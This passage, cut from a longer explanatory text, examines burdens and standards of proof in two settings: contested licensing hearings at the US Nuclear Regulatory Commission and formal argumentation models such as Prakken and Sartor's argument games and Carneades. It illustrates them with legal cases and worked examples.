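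Appeals go to the Commission, the body that heads the agency, and from there to a federal court. Under the 2004 rules, a challenger could appeal at once if the board rejected the whole request for a hearing. A challenger with one admitted contention generally had to wait until the end of the case to appeal the rejection of the others. As the NRC notes, a board's decision takes effect by default even while an appeal is pending. The agency can therefore issue a licence before the Commission has decided whether the board was wrong to refuse to hear an objection to the licence.

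### Early hearings and late contentions

The 2026 rule is mainly about speed. An executive order of May 2025 directed the agency to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors, and within a year on applications to keep existing ones running. Boards had generally held evidentiary hearings only after the staff finished their technical review. Now a hearing will start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported. The agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, estimated that hearings could start within weeks of that decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

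There are three tracks. The standard track covers the most complex cases, such as most construction permits and operating licences for commercial reactors. The focused track covers most licence renewals and amendments, and the expedited track covers the simplest cases, such as certain small increases in a reactor's power. According to the National Law Review, the agency expects cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months on the first two tracks and under six months on the expedited track.

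An early hearing makes late evidence more likely. The staff's review may uncover facts that nobody had when the parties argued, and applicants often amend their applications along the way. The agency therefore accepts some material after the first deadline. Under its March 2026 proposal, a challenger could file a late contention by showing good cause, meaning new and materially different information, and the proposed schedule left room for two complete rounds of hearings. After a later cut-off date, a new contention would also have to meet the stricter standards for reopening a closed record. The final rule keeps a cut-off of this kind. Under such a system, the plaintiff with the laboratory report could at least have argued that he had no chance to obtain it earlier.

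The proposal also addressed delaying tactics. A late contention would not count as pending until the board had found good cause for it, so nobody could hold up a licence merely by filing one. The NRC (2026) had often granted extensions of time merely because an application was complex, so it wanted to restrict them to extraordinary events outside a party's control, such as sickness or bad weather. If an extension threatened to delay the whole case beyond the staff's review, the party would have to show "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". A board had found such circumstances in 2001, when security information became unavailable after the attacks of 11 September.

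### Whether the threshold is too high

One complaint about the threshold is that it keeps out sound challenges along with poor ones. A challenger has to find the facts, recruit any experts and tie each point to the application before the other side must disclose its documents. This is much easier for an organization with lawyers and engineers than for a group of local residents. The 2026 rule also reduces what the parties must disclose once a hearing is under way. It abolishes the hearing file the staff used to provide and confirms the common practice of leaving out nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications.

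The agency's own experience partly supports the complaint. In its March proposal, the NRC wrote that non-lawyers representing groups had often misunderstood the procedure, made arguments that could not be considered in a hearing and failed to state their claims clearly, and it gave this as a reason to let only lawyers represent organizations. But a badly written contention may still identify a real fault in a reactor, and the cost of a lawyer would have kept some groups from raising one. The agency dropped the plan after public comments. It had already noted that the Commission reads non-lawyers' requests with more latitude, though they must still follow the rules.

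The case for the threshold is that hearings would otherwise become unmanageable. If a bare question were enough to get a hearing, an opponent could delay any licence by asking enough questions. Even with the threshold in place, boards have sometimes far exceeded the agency's target dates. The NRC already had this concern in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), where it wanted to focus the limited resources of the parties and its own staff. It estimated that the March 2026 proposals would save the public, the industry and the government a total of $51.7 million over five years, but that estimate covers the whole package and doesn't separate out the savings from the threshold itself.

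Another proposal that the agency dropped would have changed what a board sees before it rules on admissibility. As Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) described it, challengers would have had to substantiate their contentions more fully at the start, and applicants would have had to answer on the merits as well as on admissibility, with evidence and expert declarations. A board could then have spotted a baseless contention sooner, but challengers would have had to pay for much of a hearing before knowing whether they would get one. Boards might also have rejected contentions because they found the applicant more convincing, when the question at that stage is only whether a genuine dispute exists.

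Unlike the laboratory report, a rejected contention can still be considered. The NRC's staff must evaluate an application's safety whether or not anyone contests it, so they can follow up a point that the board refused to hear. But the challenger then has to rely on the staff to take the point seriously and gets no decision on it from the board.

This makes a wrong exclusion less harmful than it would be in an ordinary court, if the staff are competent and independent. Admitting a contention also creates more work than admitting a document, because it can start a hearing. A board therefore has better reasons for a strict threshold than the judge in the contract dispute had for excluding one report. Those reasons are weaker when the challenger knows something the staff are unlikely to find on their own.

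To test whether the boards are too strict, one could check how often later inspections, incidents or staff reviews proved the challenger right about a rejected contention. This would be a better test than the rejection rate, which could be high because most contentions are poor.

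## The three burdens of proof and how they are allocated

In an NRC licensing hearing, a challenger must offer facts or expert opinion before a board will consider an objection. The applicant must then persuade the board, and loses the issue if the evidence is evenly balanced. Lawyers call both duties a "burden of proof".

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, use a murder trial to separate the three burdens. The prosecution has evidence that the accused killed someone on purpose, and the accused claims self-defence. He has the burden of production on that issue, because the prosecution can't refute in advance every defence he might raise. He needs little evidence to meet it; some legal writers speak of a "scintilla", others of enough for reasonable minds to disagree. If he offers none, the judge decides the point against him and the jury never considers it. If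 he offers enough, he has met the burden, and it plays no further part in the trial.

The prosecution has the burden of persuasion on self-defence throughout, but this burden matters only once all the evidence is in. Unless the jurors are then convinced that the defendant did *not* act in self-defence, they must acquit him, even if they aren't convinced that he did.

The tactical burden moves back and forth between the parties. Once the prosecution has shown killing and intent, the accused has the burden, since a jury that heard nothing more would convict him. He calls a witness who says that the victim threatened him with a knife, so the prosecution has to respond. It calls a witness who says that the accused had time to run away. If the jury is likely to believe her, the accused has to respond again, perhaps by showing that she was a friend of the victim. That undercuts her testimony and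 returns the tactical burden to the prosecution.

| | Production | Persuasion | Tactical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The law or the adjudicator | The law or the adjudicator | Nobody: it follows from the state of the argument |
| When it applies | When a party has to offer evidence on an issue | At the end, once all the evidence is in | While the parties can still add evidence |
| Whether it can shift | No: it ends once the party meets it | No | Yes, any number of times |
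| Who has it on self-defence | The accused | The prosecution | Whoever would lose if the trial ended now |

Prakken and Sartor agree with the legal scholar C. R. Williams that lawyers who say the burden of production shifts are confusing it with the tactical burden. When the prosecution proves the killing, the accused comes under pressure to answer, but the prosecution's burden doesn't pass to him. If he wants to plead self-defence, he has a separate burden of production on that issue.

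The tactical burden involves some guesswork, because a party has to predict how the adjudicator will weigh the evidence. It is also heavier for the prosecution, since the accused only has to raise a doubt and the prosecution has to remove it.

In civil cases the burdens of production and persuasion usually fall on the same party. A buyer who says that she was insane when she accepted an offer has to produce evidence of her insanity and persuade the court of it. But not every objection carries both burdens. Suppose she instead denies accepting the offer, and the seller calls two witnesses who heard her accept it. If she attacks their credibility, she has only a tactical burden, because the seller still has to prove that she accepted. Her insanity would be an exception to a legal rule, while the witnesses' lack of credibility would be an exception to the rule of thumb that two people who tell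 the same story are usually right.

Some models have more than three burdens. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) defines five types. Prakken and Sartor also describe a burden of contesting, under which a Dutch or Italian civil judge has to accept any factual claim that the other side does not contest. Dutch litigants try to protect themselves by stating in every document that they deny whatever they have not clearly accepted, but according to Leenes this does not work.

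### Why the form of a rule does not settle who has the burden

One way to allocate burdens, set out by Sartor in 1995, is to derive them from the rules of law. A typical legal rule has conditions and exceptions. For example, an offer and an acceptance make a contract, unless the person accepting was insane. Whoever relies on the rule has to prove the conditions, and whoever wants to block it has to prove an exception. A program can represent this by assuming there is no exception until somebody shows one, so it doesn't need a judge to allocate the burdens.

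The approach works for much of ordinary law. Under the Dutch Civil Code, a person who claims damages has to show an unlawful act for which the defendant is answerable and the loss it caused. If there is a ground of justification, the defendant has to show it. Leenes suggests that a dialogue program could use a catalogue of the default burdens in the code's provisions.

The murder rule and the contract rule have the same form. Each has two conditions (killing and intent, offer and acceptance) and an exception that the other side can raise. Yet if the evidence on the exception is evenly balanced, the accused goes free and the buyer is bound by the contract. The difference comes from the presumption of innocence, which applies to criminal trials in general and doesn't depend on how the murder rule is written.

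People can also disagree about the form of a rule. One lawyer may say that an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless the buyer was insane, and another that a contract takes an offer, an acceptance and a sane buyer. Both would agree on every case in which the facts are known, but the second version requires the seller to prove that the buyer was sane. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, point out that disputes about the burden are often implicitly disputes about the precise form of a rule. In such a dispute, the adjudicator has to choose the form of the rule before she can use it to allocate the burden.

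Finally, the law may allow or require a different allocation for reasons of fairness. Under the Dutch code of civil procedure, the party who relies on certain facts has to prove them unless a special provision or reasonableness requires otherwise. Leenes illustrates the special provisions with a 1948 Californian case. Two hunters, Tice and Simonson, fired at the same bird, and one of them hit a third hunter, Summers. Summers could not show whose shot had hit him. Under the Dutch provision for such cases, he would not have to, because Tice and Simonson would each be liable unless they could show that their own shot did not cause the injury.

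Reasonableness can lead to a compromise. In a 1987 malpractice case, the Dutch Supreme Court left the burden of proof with the patient. But because the doctor knew more about the treatment, it required him to support his denial with enough facts to give the patient a starting point for proving the claim.

The opposite approach is to let the adjudicator decide who bears the burden. This covers all these cases, but on its own it leaves the parties unable to predict what they will have to prove, and it provides no standard for telling a good allocation from a bad one.

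Prakken combines the two approaches in his 2008 game by treating the burdens separately. The logic handles the tactical burden. The burden of production follows a default that the adjudicator can override, as she did for the court's document in the dispute over 500 euros. The burden of persuasion matters in the decision phase, when she assesses the arguments. The logic used there takes as given who has that burden on each statement.

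This division of labour is sensible, but the 2008 game has no dedicated move for the most consequential burden, so the adversaries cannot argue within the game about who should lose a tie.

### Switching roles

The logic comes from a change Prakken made in 2001 to the 1997 argument game. In the original game, the plaintiff is always the proponent, whose replies must strictly defeat the defendant's, so a tie is not enough. The plaintiff therefore has the burden of persuasion on every issue, including the defendant's insanity. This allocation suits a criminal trial but not the contract case.

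The 2001 version adds two lists of statements, one for those on which the plaintiff has the burden of persuasion and one for those on which the defendant has it. When the opponent argues for a statement on their own list, the roles switch, and that player becomes the proponent on that issue and must strictly defeat the other side's replies.

To see the effect, suppose that the buyer produces a medical certificate of her insanity, the seller produces a lucid letter that she wrote the same day, and the court finds the two equally strong. If insanity is on the buyer's list, the game goes as follows:

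1. The seller, as proponent, argues that offer and acceptance made a contract.
2. The buyer argues from the certificate that she was insane. She becomes the proponent on this issue.
3. The seller argues from the letter that she was sane. He is now the opponent, so a tie is enough.
4. The buyer needs an argument that strictly defeats the letter. She has none and may not repeat the certificate, so the seller wins.

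If the law instead required the seller to prove that the buyer was sane, the first move would be the same but the game would end sooner:

1. The seller, as proponent, argues that offer and acceptance made a contract.
2. The buyer argues from the certificate that she was insane. She remains the opponent.
3. The seller needs an argument that strictly defeats the certificate. The letter only ties with it, so he has no move and the buyer wins.

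The two games differ only in their lists. Both contain the same certificate and the same letter, which the court considers equally strong. A regulator who can't tell whether an AI system is safe enough is in the same position as the court.

### One man, two courts and the same gap in the evidence

*Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (Prakken and Sartor, 2007) reconstructs in detail an Italian case that shows such a reversal. Under a 1909 statute, ancient objects found in Italy belong to the state, but private people could keep objects found before the statute took effect. The authorities discovered ancient objects in a Mr L.'s possession and prosecuted him for archaeological theft. He replied that the objects had been dug up before 1909 and that he had inherited them.

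Italy's highest court had issued conflicting decisions on who must prove what in such prosecutions. The view that was dominant until shortly before the case required the accused to prove that he had lawfully acquired the objects. The other view required him only to explain how he came to own them, after which the prosecution had to persuade the judge that his explanation was false. The judge took the second view and acquitted Mr L., because "absolute uncertainty remained concerning the time of the unearthing".

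The state then sued him in the civil courts for the objects. This time the courts held that he had to give full proof that they were found before 1909. He couldn't, and in 2006 he lost in the highest court as well, although nothing more had been learned about when the objects were found.

In both cases the state could start from a presumption that ancient objects belong to it. The courts disagreed about how much force that presumption kept once Mr L. had given a plausible explanation. The criminal judge held that it only required him to offer an explanation, which he had done. The civil courts held that he also had to prove it, partly because most finds do belong to the state. Legal scholars disagree in much the same way. Some hold that counterevidence eliminates a presumption, while others object that this makes presumptions too weak. Prakken and Sartor argue in *More on Presumptions and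 Burdens of Proof* that these differences are largely not a matter of logic, which can show what follows from each view but not which one to adopt.

### Arguing about who has the burden

Mr L.'s disputes were largely about the burden of proof itself. In the 2001 game the lists are fixed, so the players cannot argue about them. Two later systems allow such arguments.

The protocol of Prakken and colleagues extends the two-party persuasion dialogue. When one party asks for a reason to believe a claim, the other can question whether he has to give one. They then hold a side dialogue about whether the claim or its opposite needs an argument. Prakken and Sartor think such side dialogues concern the burden of production, though they call for more research.

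Their 2007 system deals with the burden of persuasion. Statements such as "the school has the burden of persuasion on this point" become part of the language, and players support and attack them like any others. The system drops the lists, and each player can freely claim either role. A player who claims to be the opponent can reply with an argument that merely ties, but the other side may then argue that this player has the burden. If that argument succeeds, the tie isn't enough. Fixed rules keep the allocation consistent. For instance, the two parties cannot both have the burden on the same claim, nor can one have it on a claim and the other on its opposite.

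Prakken and Sartor apply the system to a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2005. The parents of a disabled child had sued their school district for the cost of a private school, arguing that the education programme it offered their son was inappropriate. The statute did not assign the burden of persuasion. A district court held that the school district had to prove the programme appropriate, but an appeal court held that the parents had to prove it inappropriate.

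In the reconstruction, the school district answers the parents' claim with an argument that the programme is appropriate. The parents reply with one that it isn't, which only ties. The school district then argues that the parents have the burden, because a party who asks for relief normally has to prove the grounds for it. The parents try two ways out:

- The school district knows more about the programme. The Court replied that the statute gave parents ways to get the information.
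- If schools had the burden, they would spend more on their programmes, which is what the statute is for. The Court accepted that this might happen, but it would also raise the costs of administration and litigation, and Congress had repeatedly amended the statute to reduce those.

The second reply is an argument that one aim of the statute takes priority over another. It leaves the parents without a move, so they lose without anyone having to decide whether the programme was appropriate.

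An argument about the burden can itself end in a tie, which raises the question of who has the burden of persuasion on the burden of persuasion. The 2007 system allows such disputes to nest to any depth. They end because the system assumes a finite stock of arguments and a proponent may not repeat one. The exception would be if both players claimed to be the opponent and repeated tied arguments forever, so the rules forbid the plaintiff, but not the defendant, to repeat an argument in that situation.

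Suppose the arguments for placing the burden on the parents and on the school district had been equally good. The two sides exchange tied arguments about the programme, and the school district repeats its own. The parents may not repeat theirs, so they have to argue, as proponents, that the school district has the burden. The district answers with the equally good argument that the parents have it. The parents must strictly defeat this argument and can't, so they lose. In effect, the plaintiff has the burden of persuasion on the main claim unless he can justify a different allocation.

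Gordon's Pleadings Game cuts off a different regress, in which the players deny each other's denials. A player who denies a denial leaves the point for trial, and the other player may no longer argue for it. The default in the 2007 system has an advantage over the final *burden* rulings in Prakken's 2008 game, because the parties can argue before it takes effect. But that system only draws conclusions from a given set of arguments, as its inventors stress, and does not model a hearing. In a real dispute, someone would still have to judge which argument about the burden was stronger.

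### Default and inverted burdens

In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (2011), Prakken and Sartor criticised role switching. In Dung's method, results depend only on which arguments defeat which, but in the role-switching game they also depend on who moved an argument and in which role. Nobody had yet found a way to define the game's results in Dung's terms, so there was no independent definition to check them against.

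Their alternative depends on distinguishing default from inverted burdens. A plaintiff normally has the burden of persuasion on the main claim, and this default burden extends to everything he puts forward in its support, including his replies to counterarguments. A burden is inverted when the law makes an exception and requires the defendant to prove a particular point in the counterargument. In Italian malpractice law, for example, the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent.

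If a plaintiff fails to meet a default burden, his claim is unproven, and the adjudicator may remain agnostic about whether it is true. But the court has to treat a doctor as negligent if she fails to meet her inverted burden.

Prakken and Sartor build this into the definition of defeat. An argument with an inverted burden no longer defeats equally strong rivals, only weaker ones. In their example, the patient argues that removing an appendix isn't a risky operation, so the injury points to negligence, while the doctor appeals to her good record. If each argument has a weight of 0.5, the patient's argument defeats the doctor's but not vice versa. Negligence is therefore justified, and so is the claim for compensation. Without the inversion, both would be only defensible, and the patient would not have proved his case. Since the inversion only changes which arguments defeat which, Dung's method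 applies again.

They also write that civil-law and common-law countries never invert the burden of persuasion in criminal cases. Their account of Mr L. makes this doubtful, because under the view that had long dominated in Italian prosecutions for archaeological theft, the accused had to prove lawful ownership.

### Labelling the arguments in two stages

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, leave the defeats alone and bring in the burden afterwards. Their first stage is Dung's procedure, without regard to burdens. In the second stage, justified arguments count as accepted and overruled ones as rejected. Only the defensible arguments need another look, and how one treats them depends on the burden:

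- If a party has the burden of persuasion on the argument's conclusion, accept the argument only if every equal or stronger rival is rejected and every argument it directly builds on is accepted. Otherwise reject it.
- If the burden is on the opposite conclusion, accept the argument unless a stronger rival is accepted or an argument it directly builds on is rejected. In either of those cases, reject it.
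- If there is no burden either way, accept the argument on the strict terms of the first rule, and reject it only on the grounds given in the second. If neither applies, leave it undecided.

Calegari and Sartor's main example is another malpractice case. A doctor is liable for harm to a patient unless she was not negligent, and a doctor who followed the medical guidelines was not negligent. The patient has suffered harm, and the evidence on whether the doctor followed the guidelines is evenly balanced. Calegari and Sartor work out the result when the doctor has the burden of proving that she was not negligent. The last column below applies their definition to the opposite allocation.

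| Conclusion of the argument | First stage | Burden on the doctor | Burden on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient suffered harm | justified | accepted | accepted |
| She followed the guidelines | defensible | undecided | undecided |
| She did not follow the guidelines | defensible | undecided | undecided |
| She was not negligent | defensible | rejected | accepted |
| She was negligent | defensible | accepted | rejected |
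| She is not liable | defensible | rejected | accepted |
| She is liable | defensible | accepted | rejected |

When the doctor has the burden, her argument that she was not negligent fails because the patient's argument that she was negligent is equally strong and has not been defeated. The patient's argument succeeds because no stronger argument opposes it. The doctor's defence against liability relies on her failed argument, so it fails too, and the harm is then enough to make her liable.

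The court thus treats the doctor as negligent without deciding whether she failed to follow the guidelines, which is what would have made her negligent. Calegari and Sartor consider this defensible, but they offer an optional last step for people who want a tidier result. In this step, whoever accepts an argument must also accept everything it builds on, so the court would have to accept that she did not follow the guidelines. That would be a strange finding, given that the evidence was evenly balanced.

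### When the burden on a claim stops short of its grounds

In the example so far, the law specifies only who has to prove negligence. A patient who sues normally also has the burden of persuasion on liability, and one would expect that burden to cover everything liability depends on. In Calegari and Sartor's example of an inverted burden, the patient has to prove that the doctor is liable, but the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent.

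The procedure evaluates the lower steps of each argument first. The evidence on negligence is tied and the doctor has the burden, so her argument is rejected and the patient's is accepted. To meet his burden on liability, the patient needs every equal or stronger rival argument to be rejected. His only rival is the doctor's defence that she is not liable, which fails because it builds on her rejected argument. His own argument builds on the harm, which nobody disputes. He has therefore met his burden on liability, even though his evidence of negligence was no better than hers.

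If the doctor no longer has a burden and the patient has only the burden on liability, the same definition leaves the two arguments about negligence undecided. The doctor's defence then no longer builds on anything rejected. It is accepted because the burden is on the opposite conclusion, liability. The patient's argument for liability is therefore rejected, and he loses on the same evidence.

The order of the steps matters. If liability were decided first, the patient would fail to remove all doubt about it, because the doubt about negligence would count against him. Deciding negligence first makes that doubt count against the doctor instead, before it can affect the claim against her.

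### Where the approaches give different answers

Calegari and Sartor also discuss a woman who shoots a burglar in her house. The evidence is balanced on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away, and the prosecution has to prove that she did not act in self-defence. Their two-stage method and the 2011 method both lead to an acquittal, but for different reasons. Under the 2011 method, self-defence and the murder charge both remain defensible, so the prosecution has not proved its case. Under the two-stage method, self-defence is accepted and the murder charge is rejected. With the optional last step, the claim that the burglar threatened her is also accepted.

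The 2011 analysis seems closer to what an acquittal means. The criminal judge who acquitted Mr L. did not find that the objects were his, and the state later won them in a civil court. Calegari and Sartor could correctly answer that their labels hold only for a given allocation of the burden, so the civil court would start afresh with another one. But a reader who saw only the labels could mistake an accepted argument for a proven one.

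The sharpest disagreement is with Carneades, a model of argument by Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton in which each statement has its own standard of proof. In the murder trial, a user of Carneades first has to enter self-defence as an exception, so that the accused must produce evidence of it. But an exception blocks the murder charge only if it meets its own standard, so if the evidence of self-defence raises only a reasonable doubt, the accused is convicted. To avoid this, the user has to rewrite the argument halfway through the trial and make the absence of self-defence a condition that the prosecution must prove. Prakken and Sartor object that the prosecution then needs a positive argument that there was no self-defence, even if it has discredited all the defence's evidence.

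The two-stage method also has gaps. Calegari and Sartor find that no complete labelling exists for some arguments that end by contradicting their own starting point. They call the model a preliminary exploration and leave different standards of proof to later work. They also take the allocation of burdens as given, as Prakken did in 2001, whereas in the 2007 system the parties can argue about it. A dispute could easily need both an argument about the allocation, as in the school case, and an inverted burden, as in the malpractice case, for instance if the doctor denied that the law required her to prove anything.

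## Standards of proof and the weighing of arguments

Calegari and Sartor's two-stage method can settle a tie, but it cannot express how far ahead one side must be to win. Courts vary this margin, so an argument that would win a civil claim for damages may be much too weak for a murder conviction. In the Carneades model, each statement has its own standard of proof, which specifies how strong the arguments for it must be compared with the arguments against it.

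*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) presents a model named after a Greek sceptic who emphasized plausible reasoning. The model only evaluates the arguments made so far. It has no rules about who may speak or when a dispute ends, so it could serve as one component of a dialogue game.

### Premises, assumptions and exceptions

An argument in Carneades is either for a statement or against it. Its premises come in three kinds:

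- An ordinary premise needs support from the start. It holds only if the arguments for it meet its standard of proof.
- An assumption holds until somebody questions it. From then on it needs support, like an ordinary premise.
- An exception is a statement that would block the argument. It does nothing until somebody supports it well enough to meet its own standard.

Once the adjudicator has accepted or rejected a statement, her decision overrides these rules.

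Suppose an engineer testifies that a dam will hold. In Gordon and colleagues' analysis of expert opinion, the ordinary premises are that she is an expert in the field and that she said the dam would hold. The assumptions are that she is a credible expert and that she based her opinion on evidence, and the other side can challenge either one just by asking. The exceptions are that she is unreliable and that her opinion conflicts with those of other experts. Whoever raises an exception has to produce evidence, because it is easier to show that an expert was once unreliable than to prove that she never was. Gordon and colleagues regard this classification of premises as a matter of policy that may differ between fields.

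An argument is applicable if all its premises hold, and a statement is acceptable if the applicable arguments for and against it meet its standard of proof. The premises of one argument may be the conclusions of others, so the evaluation begins with the most basic arguments and works up to those that depend on them. Gordon and colleagues rule out circular chains of argument and prove that the evaluation then classifies every statement as acceptable or not acceptable.

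This holds even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the neighbour in the gate dispute argues that his van was at the depot, so it can't have hit the gate. The tracker log places it there, but a depot worker says it had already left, and the two pieces of evidence are equally strong. Under Dung's method, this unresolved conflict would leave the plaintiff's claim merely defensible. In Carneades, if the statement about the depot needs a stronger argument for it than against it, the statement fails and the neighbour's argument is disregarded. The plaintiff then wins, even if that argument would have outweighed hers had its premise been accepted. Gordon and colleagues defend this kind of result on the ground that whoever relied on the premise had to prove it and did not.

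That is reasonable for a dented gate. It would be alarming if the dropped argument were that the dam has a crack, since an even chance of a crack is a good reason not to fill the reservoir. The model lets the adjudicator address this by setting a lower standard of proof for the statement about the crack than for the statement that the dam is safe.

Gordon and colleagues use this device in the murder trial, where one witness supports the plea of self-defence and another contradicts it. Once the accused has produced his evidence, the standard changes so that the plea is acceptable unless the argument against it is stronger. A criminal court would then acquit him if the two witnesses' testimony were equally strong, but the plea would fail if the victim's family sued him in a civil court.

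### Four legal standards

The 2007 article only ranks arguments as stronger or weaker, and Gordon and colleagues do not claim that any of its three simple standards adequately models a legal standard. Gordon and Walton presented a version with numerical weights in 2009. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* restates this version and gives exact definitions of four standards that courts use.

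The adjudicator appears in this version as an "audience". She has a list of statements that she takes for granted, which replaces the assumptions attached to individual arguments, and she gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. Let F be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a statement and C the weight of the strongest applicable argument against it, or 0 if there is none. The standards are then as follows:

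- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the statement.
- Preponderance of the evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the statement, and F > C.
- Clear and convincing evidence: the statement meets the preponderance standard, F > α, and F − C > β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the statement meets the clear and convincing standard, and C < γ.

Gordon and Walton leave the values of the thresholds α, β and γ to the rules of the particular kind of dialogue. Roughly, α is how strong the case must be on its own, β is how far it must outweigh the opposing case, and γ is how much opposition the adjudicator can tolerate.

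Suppose the judge in the gate dispute gives the passer-by's testimony a weight of 0.7 and the tracker log 0.4. In the first row below, α is 0.5, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.3. Each later row changes only one number.

| Change | Scintilla | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.7 for, 0.4 against) | met | met | met | not met |
| Log weighs 0.2 | met | met | met | met |
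| Log weighs 0.6 | met | met | not met | not met |
| Log weighs 0.7 | met | not met | not met | not met |
| α raised to 0.8 | met | met | not met | not met |
| β raised to 0.4 | met | met | not met | not met |
| γ raised to 0.5 | met | met | met | met |

With the original numbers, the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence that the van hit the gate, but she has not proved it beyond reasonable doubt. The neighbour has not proved the opposite either. A statement and its opposite can both be acceptable only under the scintilla standard. Under the other three, the weights alone may not decide the dispute, in which case the burden of persuasion determines who loses.

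The thresholds also have to be chosen together, because β can make α and γ redundant. F must exceed C by more than β, so it always exceeds β, and α makes no difference unless it is larger than β. Since F cannot exceed 1, C must be below 1 − β, so γ makes no difference unless it is smaller than 1 − β. With β at 0.2, the plaintiff already fails if an opposing argument weighs 0.8 or more, so a γ of 0.9 would make proof beyond reasonable doubt no harder than clear and convincing proof.

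The preponderance standard sets no minimum strength for the winning argument. An argument of strength 0.1 meets it against one of 0.05, and an argument of 0.01 meets it if the other side offers nothing. This may be acceptable in a civil court, because somebody has to bear the disputed cost whatever the court decides. But if the standard were applied to a claim that a dam or a reactor is safe, a very weak argument could succeed because nobody had the money to look for a stronger one against it.

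### Where the weights come from

The weights in the gate example are invented, and the definitions would have allowed others. A judge who preferred the tracker could have swapped them. In Prakken's 2008 game, she would have to support that preference with a priority argument, but in the numerical version of Carneades she can assign 0.7 and 0.4 without giving grounds, which leaves the losing party with nothing specific to dispute.

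It is also unclear what the weights measure. Suppose a second judge ranks the arguments in the same order as the first but gives lower weights, each the square of the first judge's. She gives the passer-by 0.49 and the log 0.16. The plaintiff still meets the preponderance standard, which depends only on the order of the weights, but her evidence is no longer clear and convincing because 0.49 is below the α of 0.5. The higher standards therefore need judges who use the scale in the same way, and the model provides no way to calibrate them.

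Later versions of Carneades, described in Gordon and Walton's *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, attach a function for weighing arguments to each argumentation scheme, which is a standard pattern of argument such as the appeal to expert opinion. A function for eyewitness testimony might give less weight to testimony the farther away the witness was and the worse the light. The parties could then see why one witness counted for more than another, and the same facts would produce the same weight in later cases. However, somebody has to choose the function, and a poorly chosen one would produce the wrong weights in case after case.

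Selinger and Koszowy (2016), in *Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, suggest reworking the account of the audience. They also suggest reconsidering how proof standards are used when several separate arguments support the same conclusion, which is a harder problem than the choice of scale.

### Many weak arguments that agree

Every standard except scintilla depends only on the strongest argument on each side. Suppose three strangers each say that they saw the van hit the gate. Each statement has a weight of 0.5, and the tracker log, which supports the defendant, has a weight of 0.6. The plaintiff loses under the preponderance standard because 0.5 is less than 0.6, and twenty more witnesses of the same quality would not help her. This seems plainly wrong if the witnesses stood in different places and have never spoken to each other.

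Adding the weights would be wrong too. Three weights of 0.5 add up to 1.5, which is above the top of the scale, and the sum would be the same even if all three witnesses had heard the story from one person. Technical evidence often depends on a shared source in this way. Three engineers may use different software and methods to conclude that a reactor site is safe from flooding, but all rely on the same rainfall record. Adding the weights of their reports would count that record three times, and if it is wrong, all three reports are probably wrong.

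The combination of several arguments for the same conclusion is known as accrual. Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, proposed three principles for it:

- A combination may be weaker than the arguments in it.
- Once arguments have been combined, they no longer count separately.
- A flawed argument may not take part in a combination.

According to the first principle, reasons can be weaker together than separately. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but a jogger may find the combination pleasant. In Prakken's legal example, two witnesses belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when these are false than when they are true, so their agreement is a reason to believe them less.

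To represent this in Carneades, one replaces the two arguments, each weighing 0.5, with a single argument that has both pieces of testimony as premises. The adjudicator then gives the new argument its own weight, above 0.5 if the witnesses are independent and below 0.5 if they tend to back each other's lies. The second principle is essential here. If the combined argument weighed 0.3 but the original two stayed in the graph, the strongest argument would still weigh 0.5, and the discovery about the witnesses would have no effect.

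This rightly leaves the judgment to the adjudicator, who can find out whether the witnesses know each other, but it provides no help with the difficult task of weighing their arguments together. The work also grows quickly, because ten arguments for one conclusion can form 1,023 combinations, and each might deserve a different weight. According to Gordon (2018), the newer model with weighing functions handles cumulative arguments without this rapid growth. Walton and Gordon (2017), in *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic*, describe a version of the software designed for this purpose. A function can calculate the weight of the combination the parties put forward, so nobody has to list the others in advance. But it can discount the engineers' shared rainfall record only if somebody has pointed out that they share it.

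### Weights and probabilities

Probability theory offers a direct answer to the problem of the strangers. Suppose a judge begins with even odds on whether the van hit the gate, and each witness is three times as likely to say it did if that is true as if it is false. One witness raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A second, independent witness raises them to 9 to 1, or 0.9. If the second witness only repeats what the first one told him, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

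*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* rejects a probabilistic reading of standards of proof. Its main reason is that probability theory needs statistics about how often things happen and how they depend on each other, and people argue about facts because they lack such statistics. Its other reason is that arguments are rarely independent.

Neither reason is decisive. Many theorists use subjective probabilities, which express how confident a person is and don't require a table of frequencies. The weights in Carneades don't come from statistics either. Probability theory can also handle dependent evidence, as in the example of the witness who repeats a story, if somebody can say how strong the dependence is. That is difficult in practice, but the adjudicator faces the same difficulty in Carneades when she has to weigh a combined argument.

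Unlike probabilities, the weights given to the two sides of a dispute need not add up to a fixed total. If the probability that the van hit the gate is 0.7, the probability that it did not is 0.3, but the weights for the two claims could be 0.7 and 0.4. A judge with hardly any evidence can therefore give both sides a low weight, whereas a probability of 0.5 is the same whether she has heard nothing or fifty witnesses who split evenly.

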